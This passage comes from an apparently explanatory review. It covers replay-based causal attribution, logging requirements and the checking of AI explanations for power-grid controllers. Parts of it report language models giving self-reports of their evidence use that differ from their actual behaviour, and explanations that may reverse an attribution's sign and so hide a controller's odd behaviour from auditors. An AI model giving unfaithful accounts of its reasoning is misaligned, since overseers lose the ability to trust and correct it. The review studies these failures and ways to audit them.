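An exact zero requires equal weights. With w = 0.6, the look-up would score −0.10 on those runs, only a fifth of its usual −0.50. Exact cancellation may therefore be rare in real systems, but a misleadingly small effect could be common. Mahale has no estimate of how often either would occur.

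The analyst needs the random numbers used in the later steps to tell a cancelled effect from a missing one. If the 0.95 is recorded, a replay can show that the draft would have reversed either rating. The analyst also needs the later actions to compute the direct effect.

An important step can also score zero if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because letting it decide again repeats the recorded action. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the new draw differed from the old one. The problem affects many controllers, including the one in the L7 example, which makes no random choices and so would repeat its action in every new draw. To test such a controller, an engineer has to change an input or force a different action, as in the test that reset L7 to 90%.

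### Two answers to "which step?"

Shah uses the marginal measure to pick the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, which is the last point where deciding again could have changed the outcome. This step need not have the largest effect.

Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and the rule picked the final step, the draft order, every time. In 52 of those runs, the look-up had the largest fixed-randomness effect, so the two methods disagreed. The other eight were probably runs in which the draft reversed the rating and the look-up scored zero.

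Either the draft or the look-up can defensibly be called the cause. The outcome became final at the draft, so that is the natural place to add an approval step. But an engineer trying to prevent a repeat should start with the look-up, because the difference came from there. If a report names "the cause" without specifying which sense is meant, readers could focus on the wrong component.

Shah's answer also depends on details of the test. If the draft always followed the rating, it would have no effect of its own, and the look-up would count as the cause under the rule. Even at q = 0.9, only one new draft in ten differs from the recorded one. In 20 replays, about two would differ, which is usually too few to rule out chance, so the look-up would again tend to count as the cause. The report should therefore state the number of replays.

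Neither method can handle steps that cause a failure only in combination. Shah scores these steps with the Shapley value, which SHAP applies to input features. In an example built so that the failure required two steps to go wrong, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step scored roughly 0. Mahale does not cover such interactions.

### What the record must contain

Mahale turns the needs of these measures into twelve requirements, R1 to R12, grouped into levels that build on one another:

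| Level | What the record allows | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole | General documentation, plus whatever logs the provider chooses to keep |
| L1 | Putting the steps of one decision in order | R1: an identifier and position for each step; R2: its type; R3: its inputs and outputs; R4: a fixed rule for scoring the outcome, without a model call |
| L2 | Replaying one step with the later randomness held fixed | R5: the key behind each random draw; R6: the probabilities at each draw; R7: model, software and hardware versions; R8: which tools are safe to rerun; R9: outside data as the tools read it |
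| L3 | Attributing a decision in a way that others can contest | R10: logs kept as long as the documentation; R11: someone accountable for the whole record, or a shared key that joins its parts; R12: effects with their signs, and a count of cases where a ratio was undefined |

Temel's completeness scores for the warehouse robot roughly cover the L1 requirements. Finding a cause requires L2, and several experiments show how easily a replay goes wrong without it.

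R5 takes no extra work if designers include it from the start, but they cannot add it afterwards. Each random number must depend only on the run, the step and the number of the replay. If the numbers come from a single running sequence, one extra draw shifts all the later ones, and the analyst measures the marginal effect without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saw a similar problem when they restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. The restored copies matched one another but diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. Saving the position in the random sequence removed every difference. The final result of the task never changed, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

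R6 is the most demanding requirement. A language model gives each possible next word a slice of the range from 0 to 1 and outputs the word whose slice contains the random number. If the changed step makes an early slice slightly wider, all the later slices move, and the same number can fall in a different word's slice. Mahale compared pairs of artificial word distributions that differed by 18%. Reusing the random number gave the same word 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 words, but only 0.4% of the time in one case with 100,000 words. Maximal coupling gave the same word 82% of the time in every case, but it needs the original probabilities, which have to be stored or recomputed.

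Replaying a decision with identical random numbers can still give a different result if the underlying calculation varies, which is the reason for R7. Mahale cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with its randomness switched off gave 80 different answers to 1,000 copies of one prompt, because the arithmetic depended on how busy the server was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared four pairs of identical calls to a model hosted by another company, and none of the pairs matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. A utility that rents its model may therefore only be able to compare averages over many replays.

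The case for R9 is that a graph of the steps can look normal when a tool has failed. In *DNative-Twin*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded business decisions as graphs and replayed them in an isolated copy of the system. In one test, a detector that saw only the graph classified all 40 unrecorded tool time-outs as harmless. In another, it found none of the 90 cases that needed further review. It found 60 when it was also given the recorded conditions of the replay, and all 90 when the results of verification checks were added.

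R12 guards against a misleading percentage, which can arise when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. This happens, for example, if a rating look-up raises the urgency directly but also triggers a check that lowers it. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. Dividing the mediated effect by the total gives a "share" of 133% for the later steps.

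There is no agreed way to score how good such records are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey the field and list four metrics that researchers have proposed but not yet put into agreed, usable form:

- **Trace completeness** is the share of what happened that is in the record. Measuring it requires a second, exhaustive record for comparison.
- **Dependency coverage** is the share of real dependencies between steps that the record shows. Testers can find these by replay, at the cost of one replay for each possible link.
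- **Temporal consistency** counts contradictions in time, such as the use of data after it had expired. It needs no outside reference.
- **Provenance accuracy** is the share of recorded links that are correct. This is the hardest to define, because experts can reasonably draw different graphs of the same run.

Replay could therefore help to validate logs, as well as the other way round.

### How far the evidence goes

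Mahale checked the measures only on small planted examples and artificial word distributions. The paper includes a detailed plan for testing whether the steps that caused a deployed system's decisions can be identified from its logs, but Mahale had no access to such a system and didn't run the experiment. No provider has tried to meet the twelve requirements. Meeting them would make attribution possible, but not necessarily accurate.

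*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides better evidence that replay can work with real language models, at least in a simulated office. Canale and Soulis had models run the back office of an imaginary online shop and collected 62 failures. Another model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The software rebuilt the exact state before that step, checked that every earlier observation was identical, made the replacement and let the original model continue from there five times.

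score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action replayed

The second term matters because a model may succeed on a second try without any help. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points. This score shows that the replacement repaired the run, but not necessarily that it identified the original cause, since a good late action can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier. Canale and Soulis also kept only runs whose outcomes were stable when restarted, which excluded 40 of 143 candidates.

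### Replay in a physical plant

A computer can restore a simulated shop exactly because the shop is software, but nobody can return a physical power grid to the state it was in at 17:40.

To find out why the controller ordered the shift from generator A to generator B, an engineer can rerun it on its recorded inputs. But those inputs aren't enough to find out what would have happened if the controller had cut wind farm W instead. The reading of 482 MW at 17:45 reflects the shift, so only a simulation can supply the reading the controller would need for its next decision.

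*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) shows what such a simulation has to hold fixed. Liu and Tian ran an average of eight different actions from each of 2,860 states of a simulated grid after an outage. All the branches from a state had the same outage, history, and later demand and generation. Nobody intervened again after the first action, so any difference between branches came from that action. Replaying a real controller would be harder because it would keep making decisions in every branch.

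Liu and Tian also trained a neural network to predict the branches, and it ordered pairs of redispatch actions correctly 80.6% of the time. That may be useful for choosing an action quickly, but an investigator with time to run the full simulation has little reason to accept errors in about one comparison in five.

For a real grid, someone first has to build the digital starting state from measurements. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes this step for field studies in general. An engineer can then test the simulation by running the recorded actions through it unchanged. In the L7 example, the simulation predicted 480 MW and the meter later showed 482 MW, a difference of 2 MW. Mahale's rule for software replays is to report no effect smaller than the error of an unchanged replay. By that standard, a claimed difference of 1 MW on L7 would be too small to report.

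Accuracy for the action taken doesn't guarantee accuracy for the alternatives. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) tries to measure accuracy for the alternatives and reports a counterfactual accuracy above 84% on three industrial data sets, so up to one case in six could be wrong.

Two further problems are specific to control. A replay must never send a real command to a generator, so R8 requires it to block unsafe tools and record that it did. If an operator approved or changed an action, that decision was also a step in the chain. An engineer can repeat the recorded decision or assume a different one, but can't have the operator decide again under the same conditions.

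### A schema for checking reasons before acting

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, July 2026) presents a log format with the same name as Temel's but a different purpose. It records the claims, evidence and objections behind a proposed action, and the system is not allowed to act until the record has a verdict.

Chang and Chang's example is a simulated flood rescue. A forecasting model gives a boat trip through the North Channel a 0.92 chance of success. But its support score, which measures how well its data cover the situation, is only 0.28, and its unfamiliarity score is 0.82. The unfamiliarity score is above the permitted threshold, so the record's verdict is "defer", with a request for a drone to inspect the channel. The drone finds debris. A new entry marks the North Channel route as rejected, the old entry is kept, and the boat takes a longer southern route. Chang and Chang chose all the numbers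 for illustration and have not tested the format in a rescue.

The format's scores measure compliance with a declared policy, the thresholds and weights somebody set in advance. With an unfamiliarity limit of 0.9, the same forecast would have passed that check. If the software blocks every action that fails a check, the record contains the true reason for the delay. But it doesn't show why the forecasting model produced 0.92. Finding that out would require replaying or ablating the model.

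The checks also test only whether a record's fields are consistent, not whether they are true. Chang and Chang acknowledge that a program could invent evidence and still pass every check. Part of their remedy is to remove the decisive evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

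## Written explanations checked against the log

Operators and auditors usually read a sentence or two about a decision and open the log only if something looks wrong. If those sentences misstate the log, a complete log is little help. Nanduri and colleagues did not score the summaries that a language model wrote for their fault detector, but such summaries are fairly simple to score when there is a log to check them against. The score measures semantic fidelity, which is how well the text matches the log.

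### Counting claims

The evaluator splits the text into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own, and looks for the log entry that each claim is about. Two shares follow:

support = claims that the log confirms ÷ all claims in the text

coverage = important log entries that the text mentions ÷ all important log entries

Suppose a language model describes the L7 decision like this: "L7 was carrying 540 MW against a limit of 500 MW. Moving 100 MW from generator B to generator A brings it to 96% of the limit and overloads no other line." But the log records the opposite shift, from A to B. It also records that B could raise its output by at most 100 MW in five minutes, so the order used all of that capacity. The explanation omits this, though an operator facing a second overload would need to know it.

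| Important entry in the log | Claim in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L7 carries 540 MW | 540 MW | Confirmed |
| L7's limit is 500 MW | 500 MW | Confirmed |
| The shift is 100 MW | 100 MW | Confirmed |
| Output moves from A to B | From B to A | Contradicted |
| L7 falls to 96% | 96% | Confirmed |
| No other line exceeds its limit | No other line | Confirmed |
| B can rise by at most 100 MW | – | Omitted |

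Support is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Coverage is 6 ÷ 7, or 86%. If the evaluator gives no credit for a misstated entry, coverage is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%.

Despite these scores, an operator who followed the text by hand would make the overload much worse, because moving 100 MW from B to A would add 60 MW to L7 and take it to 120% of its limit. The formula gives this error the same weight as a wrong last digit in the flow. The support score is also easy to inflate, since adding 14 true but trivial readings would raise it to 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. It is safer to list contradictions separately and to fail any text that gets a direction, a limit or a piece of equipment wrong, whatever its score.

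Coverage depends on who decides what is important. If the list of important items also included the wind farm option, which passed the simulation but lost on its score, coverage would drop to 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Each kind of reader needs a separate list, preferably written by someone who has not yet seen the explanation.

### Similar words, opposite meaning

Many studies skip the claims and compare the generated text with a reference text that a person wrote. ROUGE-L, a common score, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. With "Moving 100 MW from generator A to generator B brings L7 to 96%" as the reference, it prefers the wrong sentence:

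| Generated sentence | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 100 MW from generator B to generator A brings L7 to 96% | No | 85% |
| Output shifts by 100 MW from A to B, which lowers L7 to 96% | Yes | 67% |

A score that ignored word order altogether would give the reversed sentence 100%.

BERTScore is meant to capture meaning. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its sense in context, pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on financial sentences that differed only in a number. "A 2% revenue increase" and "a 20% revenue increase" scored 0.97 out of 1. A 4% increase scored as more similar to a 40% increase than to a 3.56% increase, partly because the software matches 4 with 40 as if they were similar words. In the hardest test, BERTScore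 had to pick which of two unrelated sentence pairs contained the smaller numerical change. It was right 48% of the time, and a version trained on financial text was right 49% of the time. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) points out that BERTScore also has trouble with negation, because a sentence and its opposite can get similar numbers.

A text can even score fairly well without depending on the data. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), on reconstructing language from brain recordings, reports non-trivial BERT-based scores for fixed outputs that did not depend on the recordings. A stock explanation of a grid decision could probably score fairly well too.

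Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026), in *HiFi-XAI*, used both scores to evaluate written alerts about attacks on computer networks. Their system fits a small statistical model to similar traffic and uses it to compute a variant of conditional Shapley values. It then passes the ten highest-ranked features to Gemma 2B, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 descriptions of attacks.

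They tested the attributions by removing the highest-ranked features and measuring the drop in recall, the average share of each type of attack that a detector catches. Removing the top 30 of 46 features lowered one detector's recall by 63 percentage points. A comparable detector lost only 1 point when they removed the features that SHAP ranked highest. The two detectors were separate models, so the ranking may not explain the whole gap.

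The researchers tested the text much less rigorously. They compared it with explanations they had written for 100 cases, and it scored 0.91 on ROUGE-L and 0.99 on BERTScore. The paper includes two sample alerts. One describes a slow, covert theft of data and the other describes a flood of traffic or a scan, but neither cites any measurements. A count of their claims would put their coverage of the ten features at or near zero. Awasthi and colleagues warn that a fluent model can turn poor attributions into a misleading story. The story can also be misleading when the attributions are good, if it leaves them out.

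### Letting a program compare the facts

A language model can extract the claims from an explanation, and a simple program can then compare them with the log. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposed this for texts that explain SHAP values, and He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used it to correct drafts automatically. The model extracts the rank, sign and value that the draft gives for each of the four most important features, and a rule compares these with the SHAP table. One draft about a student gave a wrong figure for going out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the order of two features. The program found all three errors and sent them back for a rewrite. In He and Martens's best setup, three rounds of correction cut the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

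*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) notes that language models may flip the sign of a counterintuitive attribution, so reversed signs are not always random errors. This would be particularly bad in a control room, where an auditor needs to see if a controller has learned to do something odd, such as raising output at a generator that feeds an overloaded line. A language model might reverse the sign to match how grids normally work, which would hide the behavior from the auditor.

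The method works when the log has a field for each fact in the explanation. A rule can compare "from B to A" with the recorded action, but it can't easily check a sentence such as "the controller had enough information to act".

### From a trace to a report to a narrative

Agents built on language models leave longer and messier logs, full of searches, tool outputs and notes. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) first turn such a log into a structured report, then turn the report into prose.

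A program first converts the trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations, and a language model splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent's next action suggests it treated as settled, and what evidence the agent had. Every proposal must include a pointer to a place in the trace. Ordinary code discards pointers that don't match any entry or that match the wrong kind, and assembles the rest into a report. In a separate call, the model then turns the report into a narrative, with instructions to add nothing.

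The report also labels mismatches between behaviour and evidence. If an adviser for L7 needed to confirm the line's rating but recommended the shift without looking it up, the label would be "ungrounded". If a tool had returned the rating and the adviser carried on as if it were missing, the label would be "missed external evidence".

When a narrative is written from a report of the trace, it can be faithful to the report, if it matches the report, or to the trace, if it matches what the agent did. If the report had the L7 shift backwards, a sentence that repeated the error would be faithful to the report but not to the trace.

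Vineis and colleagues collected 548 traces of agents that answered research questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. They compared their pipeline with two shortcuts. In one, the same model filled in the whole report from a single prompt, and the same narrator wrote it up. In the other, the model explained the raw trace without a report.

A human annotator wrote a reference report for each of 32 traces. On average, the pipeline's reports reproduced 82% of the reference entries, while the single-prompt reports reproduced 6%. The scoring was strict, since one wrong pointer failed an entry. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also lightweight, so a stronger model might do much better with a single prompt.

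The next table shows the share of narratives that the human and a language-model judge each rated positively. For faithfulness, "partially agree" counted as positive. For the second row, the human checked the narrative against the trace, while the judge saw only the pipeline's report.

| Human / judge | Pipeline (32 narratives) | Single-prompt report (31) | No report (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to its own report | 100% / 97% | 90% / 100% | – |
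| Faithful to the trace | 100% / 97% | 87% / 48% | 48% / 26% |
| Contains the essentials | 94% / 94% | 48% / 71% | 70% / 100% |
| Clear and well organised | 94% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 57% / 48% |
| Good explanation overall | 97% / 91% | 55% / 68% | 22% / 83% |

In the middle column, nearly all single-prompt reports were wrong by the strict score, but the human found 87% of the narratives based on them at least partly faithful to the trace, because a short summary leaves out most of the details that the report got wrong. However, fewer than half of these narratives contained the essentials, as the third row shows. A text can be faithful largely because it says little, so a support score needs to be reported with a coverage score.

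Direct explanation also failed to produce a narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts each, whereas the pipeline produced one for every trace. In some cases the trace was too long for the model to process.

The human results come from only 12 questions, and the annotator's reference followed the pipeline's format, which may have slightly favoured the pipeline. The pipeline also uses the agent's next action to infer what the agent took as settled, so finding out which piece of evidence changed that action would still require a replay.

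### How far to trust a language-model judge

People can't read every explanation a controller produces, so researchers increasingly use another language model to grade them. The judge in this study, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, was too lenient in most respects. It identified 11 of the 33 narratives that the human rated poor overall and 9 of the 25 that lacked essentials. It was most lenient with narratives written without a report, approving 83% of them overall, while the human approved 22%.

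This leniency distorts comparisons between methods. On a four-point scale, the human rated the pipeline's narratives 0.85 points higher than the direct ones for containing the essentials. On a much larger set of 417 pairs, the judge's scores for the two methods differed by 0.07 points, and 395 pairs were tied. A utility that relied only on the judge's scores to choose explanation software could easily conclude that the two methods were equally thorough.

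The judge did far better when it could check the narratives against the pipeline's report. It then flagged 14 of the 16 narratives that the human considered unfaithful to the trace, along with 20 that the human did not. It is still a useful filter, because an auditor who read only the flagged narratives would read 34 instead of 86 and miss two unfaithful ones.

These figures apply to one judge and to question-answering agents. A utility could test its own judge with little effort by taking explanations known to be correct, reversing a direction or deleting a constraint in some of them, and counting how many of these errors the judge finds. A program is the better choice for checking numbers and directions.

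### Attributions and traces for the same agents

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions with traces, and its main evidence also comes from a judge. The paper first computes attributions for models that sort job advertisements. Slightly altering the inputs left the ranking of features fairly stable for a simple model (a rank correlation of 0.86) and less stable for a neural network (0.61). As with the fault detector, stability doesn't show that a ranking is right.

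They then collected 50 runs of an agent that handles airline customers' requests. GPT-5 read each trace, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked six kinds of error. The error most strongly associated with failure was losing track of the situation, for example by relying on an outdated booking. It occurred in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% of the time for runs without it.

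Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success from the six yes/no marks, then computed SHAP values to measure how much each mark contributed to the predictions. Straying from the customer's goal contributed most, followed by losing track of the situation. The SHAP values couldn't show where a particular run went wrong, and the researchers conclude that agents need explanations based on traces.

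The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison was uneven. Six marks for a whole run contain no information about individual steps, so no attribution method could have recovered any. The evidence for the traces is also thin. Judging by the percentages, GPT-5 found the error in only 16 runs, 6 of which succeeded, and nobody checked its marks against human ones. One error, using a tool incorrectly, was more common in successful runs, perhaps because the agent attempted more in them. The researchers describe the links between errors and failure as correlations.

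Their more widely useful proposal is to give readers the explanation in a packet with the evidence it refers to and the results of any checks on it. For L7, the packet would contain the two sentences, the trace and the list of confirmed, contradicted and omitted entries.

### A genuine citation that justifies nothing

Links from text to log make checking faster, but a link can work even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose an account of the L7 decision reads, "The controller rejected the wind farm option because line L9 would have reached 103%", with a link to candidate 3 in the trace. The entry exists and the figure is correct, but candidate 3 was switching lines at a substation. The wind farm option passed the simulation and was rejected because the network scored it 0.17 against 0.71.

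In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested a citation check in a setting far from infrastructure. A language model assessed 216 invented job-interview answers on three criteria each, making 648 assessments, and quoted the passages behind its verdicts. A program then checked whether each quotation occurred in the answer. It verified the quotations in 608 assessments, and another 34 needed no quotation. The remaining six failed, five because the program could not verify the quotation and one because the quotation matched only the context.

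The check therefore changed very little. The number of recommendations that disagreed with the reference verdicts fell from 9 to 8, and in an earlier round with another 216 answers the number stayed at 26. The reference verdicts are a rough standard because most came from the same family of models that wrote the answers. Still, the model evidently was not inventing quotations, and when it was wrong, the quotation was usually real. Alsayed notes that a real quotation can be irrelevant, ambiguous or insufficient.

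Alsayed also withheld recommendations unless the model reached the same verdict on three wordings of an answer, but this did not solve the problem either. In the final test, it removed 11 more recommendations, 10 of which had agreed with the reference.

A checker needs to test whether the cited entry implies the claim. Vineis and colleagues include such a test as an option in their pipeline. For the L7 sentence, the test would have to detect that an entry about substation switching doesn't support a claim about a wind farm. That takes some understanding of the log, so it usually means using a language-model judge again. Simple rules can help, such as requiring a claim about the wind farm to cite an entry that names it.

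### Summaries for grid operators

None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps the person reading it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* finds that most papers on language-model agents for power systems never test with people whether the explanations lead to better decisions or well-placed trust. The agents display their reasoning steps and tool calls, but so far this has mainly been shown to help with debugging.

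The review also finds that some systems store each analysis as a sequence of steps, but few papers specify how to record an operator's override or who approved an action, or how to protect the log from tampering. These gaps limit what a checker can verify. For example, if the log has no entry for approvals, nobody can confirm or refute the sentence "the shift supervisor approved the move".

Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe an interface they have built that lets a language model run the French operator RTE's grid simulations. They want every summary to be traceable to the underlying data and tool calls. The interface can also export a study as a program that an engineer can rerun.

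A full simulation often produces more results than a language model can take in, so the interface filters them first, for example by dropping limit violations that it classes as non-binding. The complete results remain available on request. An evaluator should measure a summary's coverage against the complete results, because a summary could mention everything the model received and still omit a violation that the filter removed. Picault and Goubet report that the agent has completed multi-step studies in preliminary tests, including on grids of realistic size. Trials to test whether RTE's staff find the system useful and its explanations clear are still being planned.

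## Language models diagnosing grid faults: stated and actual use of evidence

A summary can match the log perfectly without showing which evidence a language model used to reach its conclusion. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model to report what it used. Zhao, Yue and Wang (2026) tested such self-reports in *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis* by removing evidence and checking whether the diagnosis changed.

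The models diagnose problems on simulated grids using the topology (which lines and substations are connected), measurements, and a written account of the incident. They perform five tasks: identifying a change in the topology, finding a bottleneck, classifying an event, checking whether the grid could withstand the loss of any single component, and estimating the impact of congestion. A model could classify an event correctly by copying the label from the incident text and ignoring everything else, but it would then be wrong whenever the text was wrong.

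### Three sets of weights

For each case, the audit compares three sets of weights, each of which divides a total of 1 among the sources:

- Reported reliance, s, is the self-report. The model states how much it relied on each source.
- Registered importance, g, is how much each source ought to matter for the task. Engineers fix these weights before any model sees a test question.
- Behavioural reliance, b, is how much the answer changes when an ablation removes each source. This applies the deletion test for single features to whole bodies of evidence.

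For source i, the formulas are

gᵢ = aᵢwᵢ ÷ Σ aₗwₗ

δᵢ = d( answer with all sources, answer without source i )

bᵢ = δᵢ ÷ Σ δₗ

where wᵢ is the engineers' weight for the source, aᵢ records whether the source is available, and Σ adds up all the sources. The distance d depends on the kind of answer. If the model gives a probability for each possible label, d is the share of probability that moves from some labels to others. If it gives only a label, d is 1 when the label changes and 0 when it doesn't. For a numerical estimate, d is the size of the change divided by a preset tolerance, up to a maximum of 1.

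In an invented example, a model names L7 as the bottleneck:

| | Measurements | Topology | Incident text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered importance (g) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reported reliance (s) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change in answer after removal (δ) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Behavioural reliance (b) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The model's explanation lists the measurements as its main evidence, as the engineers think it should, but its answer depends mainly on the grid topology. The model may be naming a line because of how important that line looks on the grid map.

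Zhao and colleagues compare the sets in pairs, using cosine similarity:

sim(s, g) = Σ sᵢgᵢ ÷ ( √Σsᵢ² × √Σgᵢ² )

A score of 1 means identical proportions, and 0 means that the two sets have no source in common.

| Comparison | Name in the audit | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report and registered importance | Claimed alignment | 1.00 |
| Ablation and registered importance | Behavioural grounding | 0.80 |
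| Self-report and ablation | Explanation fidelity | 0.80 |

Only the last row measures fidelity, since it compares the explanation directly with the model's behaviour.

The self-report gets a fairly high fidelity score, 0.80, even though it names the wrong main source. Cosine similarity is lenient here because no weight can be negative, so any two sets that spread their weight over the same sources will score fairly high. A model that always reported equal reliance on all three sources would score 0.85 in this example, and at least 0.58 whatever the true weights were. An evaluator can guard against this by also reporting how often the reported and true weights agree on the most important source.

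The score can also be too low. If a model returns only labels, each δ is 0 or 1, so an ablation cannot produce weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The closest possible weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which score 0.94.

### Making the ablation fair

The software removes a source by replacing it with an "unavailable" marker. The question, the other sources, the output format and the model's settings stay the same. The answer might still change for a reason other than the missing evidence, such as the shorter prompt. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a sham edit, which changes the formatting in the same way but leaves the evidence in place. If the answer changes after a sham edit, the model is reacting to the layout. Positive controls test whether removing a source changes the answer on tasks for which the engineers consider that source important.

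An ablation is valid only if both answers are in the required format and the edit preserves the physical facts of the case. The total change, r = Σδᵢ, must also exceed a threshold; otherwise the case is inconclusive. Without this threshold, a model whose answer changed by only 0.001 for each source would appear to rely on all three equally.

The audit separately measures whether each source helps or harms:

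Δᵢ = average of [ task score with all sources − task score without source i ]

The value is positive if the source improves the answers and negative if it makes them worse. The weights in b can't show this because they measure only how much the answer changes.

A response passes if it meets five conditions:

1. The output is valid.
2. Every ablation of the case is valid.
3. The total change r is above its threshold.
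4. The task score reaches a set minimum.
5. Behavioural grounding reaches a set minimum.

This rule does not include the self-report, so a model that answered correctly and used the right evidence would pass even if its account of that use were entirely false. The audit has a separate diagnosis for that mismatch, so an auditor who cares about explanations needs to check the diagnosis as well as whether the model passed.

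### What the audit found

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B (the B stands for billions of parameters) on standard test grids with 39 and 118 buses. They used five scenario families for each task on each grid, 50 in total. Each family describes one physical situation in three versions. In the aligned version the text fits the other evidence, in the shortcut version it offers an easy route to the answer, and in the conflict version it contradicts other evidence. Testing three models on all 150 versions gave 450 observations.

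The study used 2,606 model calls, exactly five for each observation and four for each of 89 later re-audits. Of the five calls per observation, one used the full evidence and three tested ablations. That leaves only one call for a sham edit, although the method describes a sham edit for every ablation.

The next table gives average scores. "Stressed" covers the shortcut and conflict versions. The task score is accuracy, except for the congestion estimates, where it is 1 minus the normalised error.

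| Model, number of buses | Task score, aligned | Task score, stressed | Grounding, aligned | Grounding, stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 39 | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.983 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3 4B, 118 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.966 |
| Ministral 3 8B, 39 | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.966 | 0.951 |
| Ministral 3 8B, 118 | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.974 | 0.967 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 39 | 0.896 | 0.834 | 0.887 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 118 | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.963 | 0.949 |

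The models used the engineering evidence. In the aligned cases, removing the topology lowered the task score by 0.55 on average, and removing the measurements lowered it by 0.46. The stress had little effect overall, and the two smaller models scored slightly better under it. One reason is that the shortcut text raised the score by 0.06, although the engineers had given it no importance. The effect of the conflicting text ranged from −0.08 to +0.10 and averaged close to zero.

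In the stressed cases, claimed alignment exceeded behavioural grounding by 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.036). The models therefore slightly overstated how well their use of evidence matched the engineers' expectations. The gap is small, but cosine similarity makes most gaps look small. On the 39-bus grid, Ministral scored 0.994 for claimed alignment and 0.951 for grounding. A score of about 0.95 can mean that the main source has lost a quarter of its weight, as when the registered weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model's are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The tables give claimed alignment only for the stressed cases, so they don't show whether the stress caused the gap.

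The tables also omit explanation fidelity, the direct comparison of self-report and ablation. The other two scores limit its possible values, because each is a cosine and corresponds to an angle. In a single case with Ministral's average scores, the self-report would be about 6 degrees from the registered weights and the ablation about 18 degrees. The self-report and ablation would then be 12 to 24 degrees apart, which gives a fidelity between 0.91 and 0.98. That is high, but a model could score well without any access to its own workings if it had learned from textbooks which evidence matters for each task and mostly used that evidence.

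### Correcting the failures

Of the 300 stressed observations, 89 failed the pass rule and were eligible for correction: 16 from Qwen3, 28 from Ministral and 45 from Gemma. Depending on the diagnosis, the software could hide text that gave away the outcome, require the model to cite admissible evidence, or run a power-flow check. It then repeated the ablations on the new response.

The average task score rose from 0.452 to 0.893 on the 75 cases with valid results before and after. Grounding rose from 0.816 to 0.979 on 66 cases. All the missing cases came from Gemma, which often broke the required output format. Gemma also gained the least, about 0.19 points compared with 0.62 for each of the other models. If the 14 cases without a valid task score had not improved, the average gain would drop from 0.44 to 0.37.

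Some of the gain may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues selected cases because they had failed and report no rerun without a correction. If the models' answers varied at all from run to run, some failures would have disappeared anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a similar bias in tests of written reasoning. When the same samples are used to select cases and to measure them, lucky or unlucky results distort the measurement. They now use 60% of the samples for selection and the rest for measurement. A power-flow check can also supply the answer itself, in which case the higher score is a poor measure of how well the model reads the evidence.

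The pass rule was fairly good at recognising failures the researchers had planted. Its balanced accuracy, which gives failures and sound cases equal weight, ranged from 0.87 to 0.94 across models. It wrongly failed 6% to 22% of sound cases, so a utility using it would need people to check for false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The models are small, the grids are simulated, and there are only five families for each task on each grid. The ablations show how much an answer depends on a source, but not how the model processes it. Removing one source at a time can also miss evidence that appears in two of them, as with the main and backup current meters. For instance, the topology and the incident text may both record that L7 is disconnected. Testing every combination of three sources takes seven ablations instead of three, which is practical for an audit.

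### The hint experiments of 2023 and 2025

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much more detailed than three weights, and an operator could easily take it for a record of how the model reached its diagnosis. Researchers have tested that assumption mostly by planting hints, which work like the shortcut text in the grid study.

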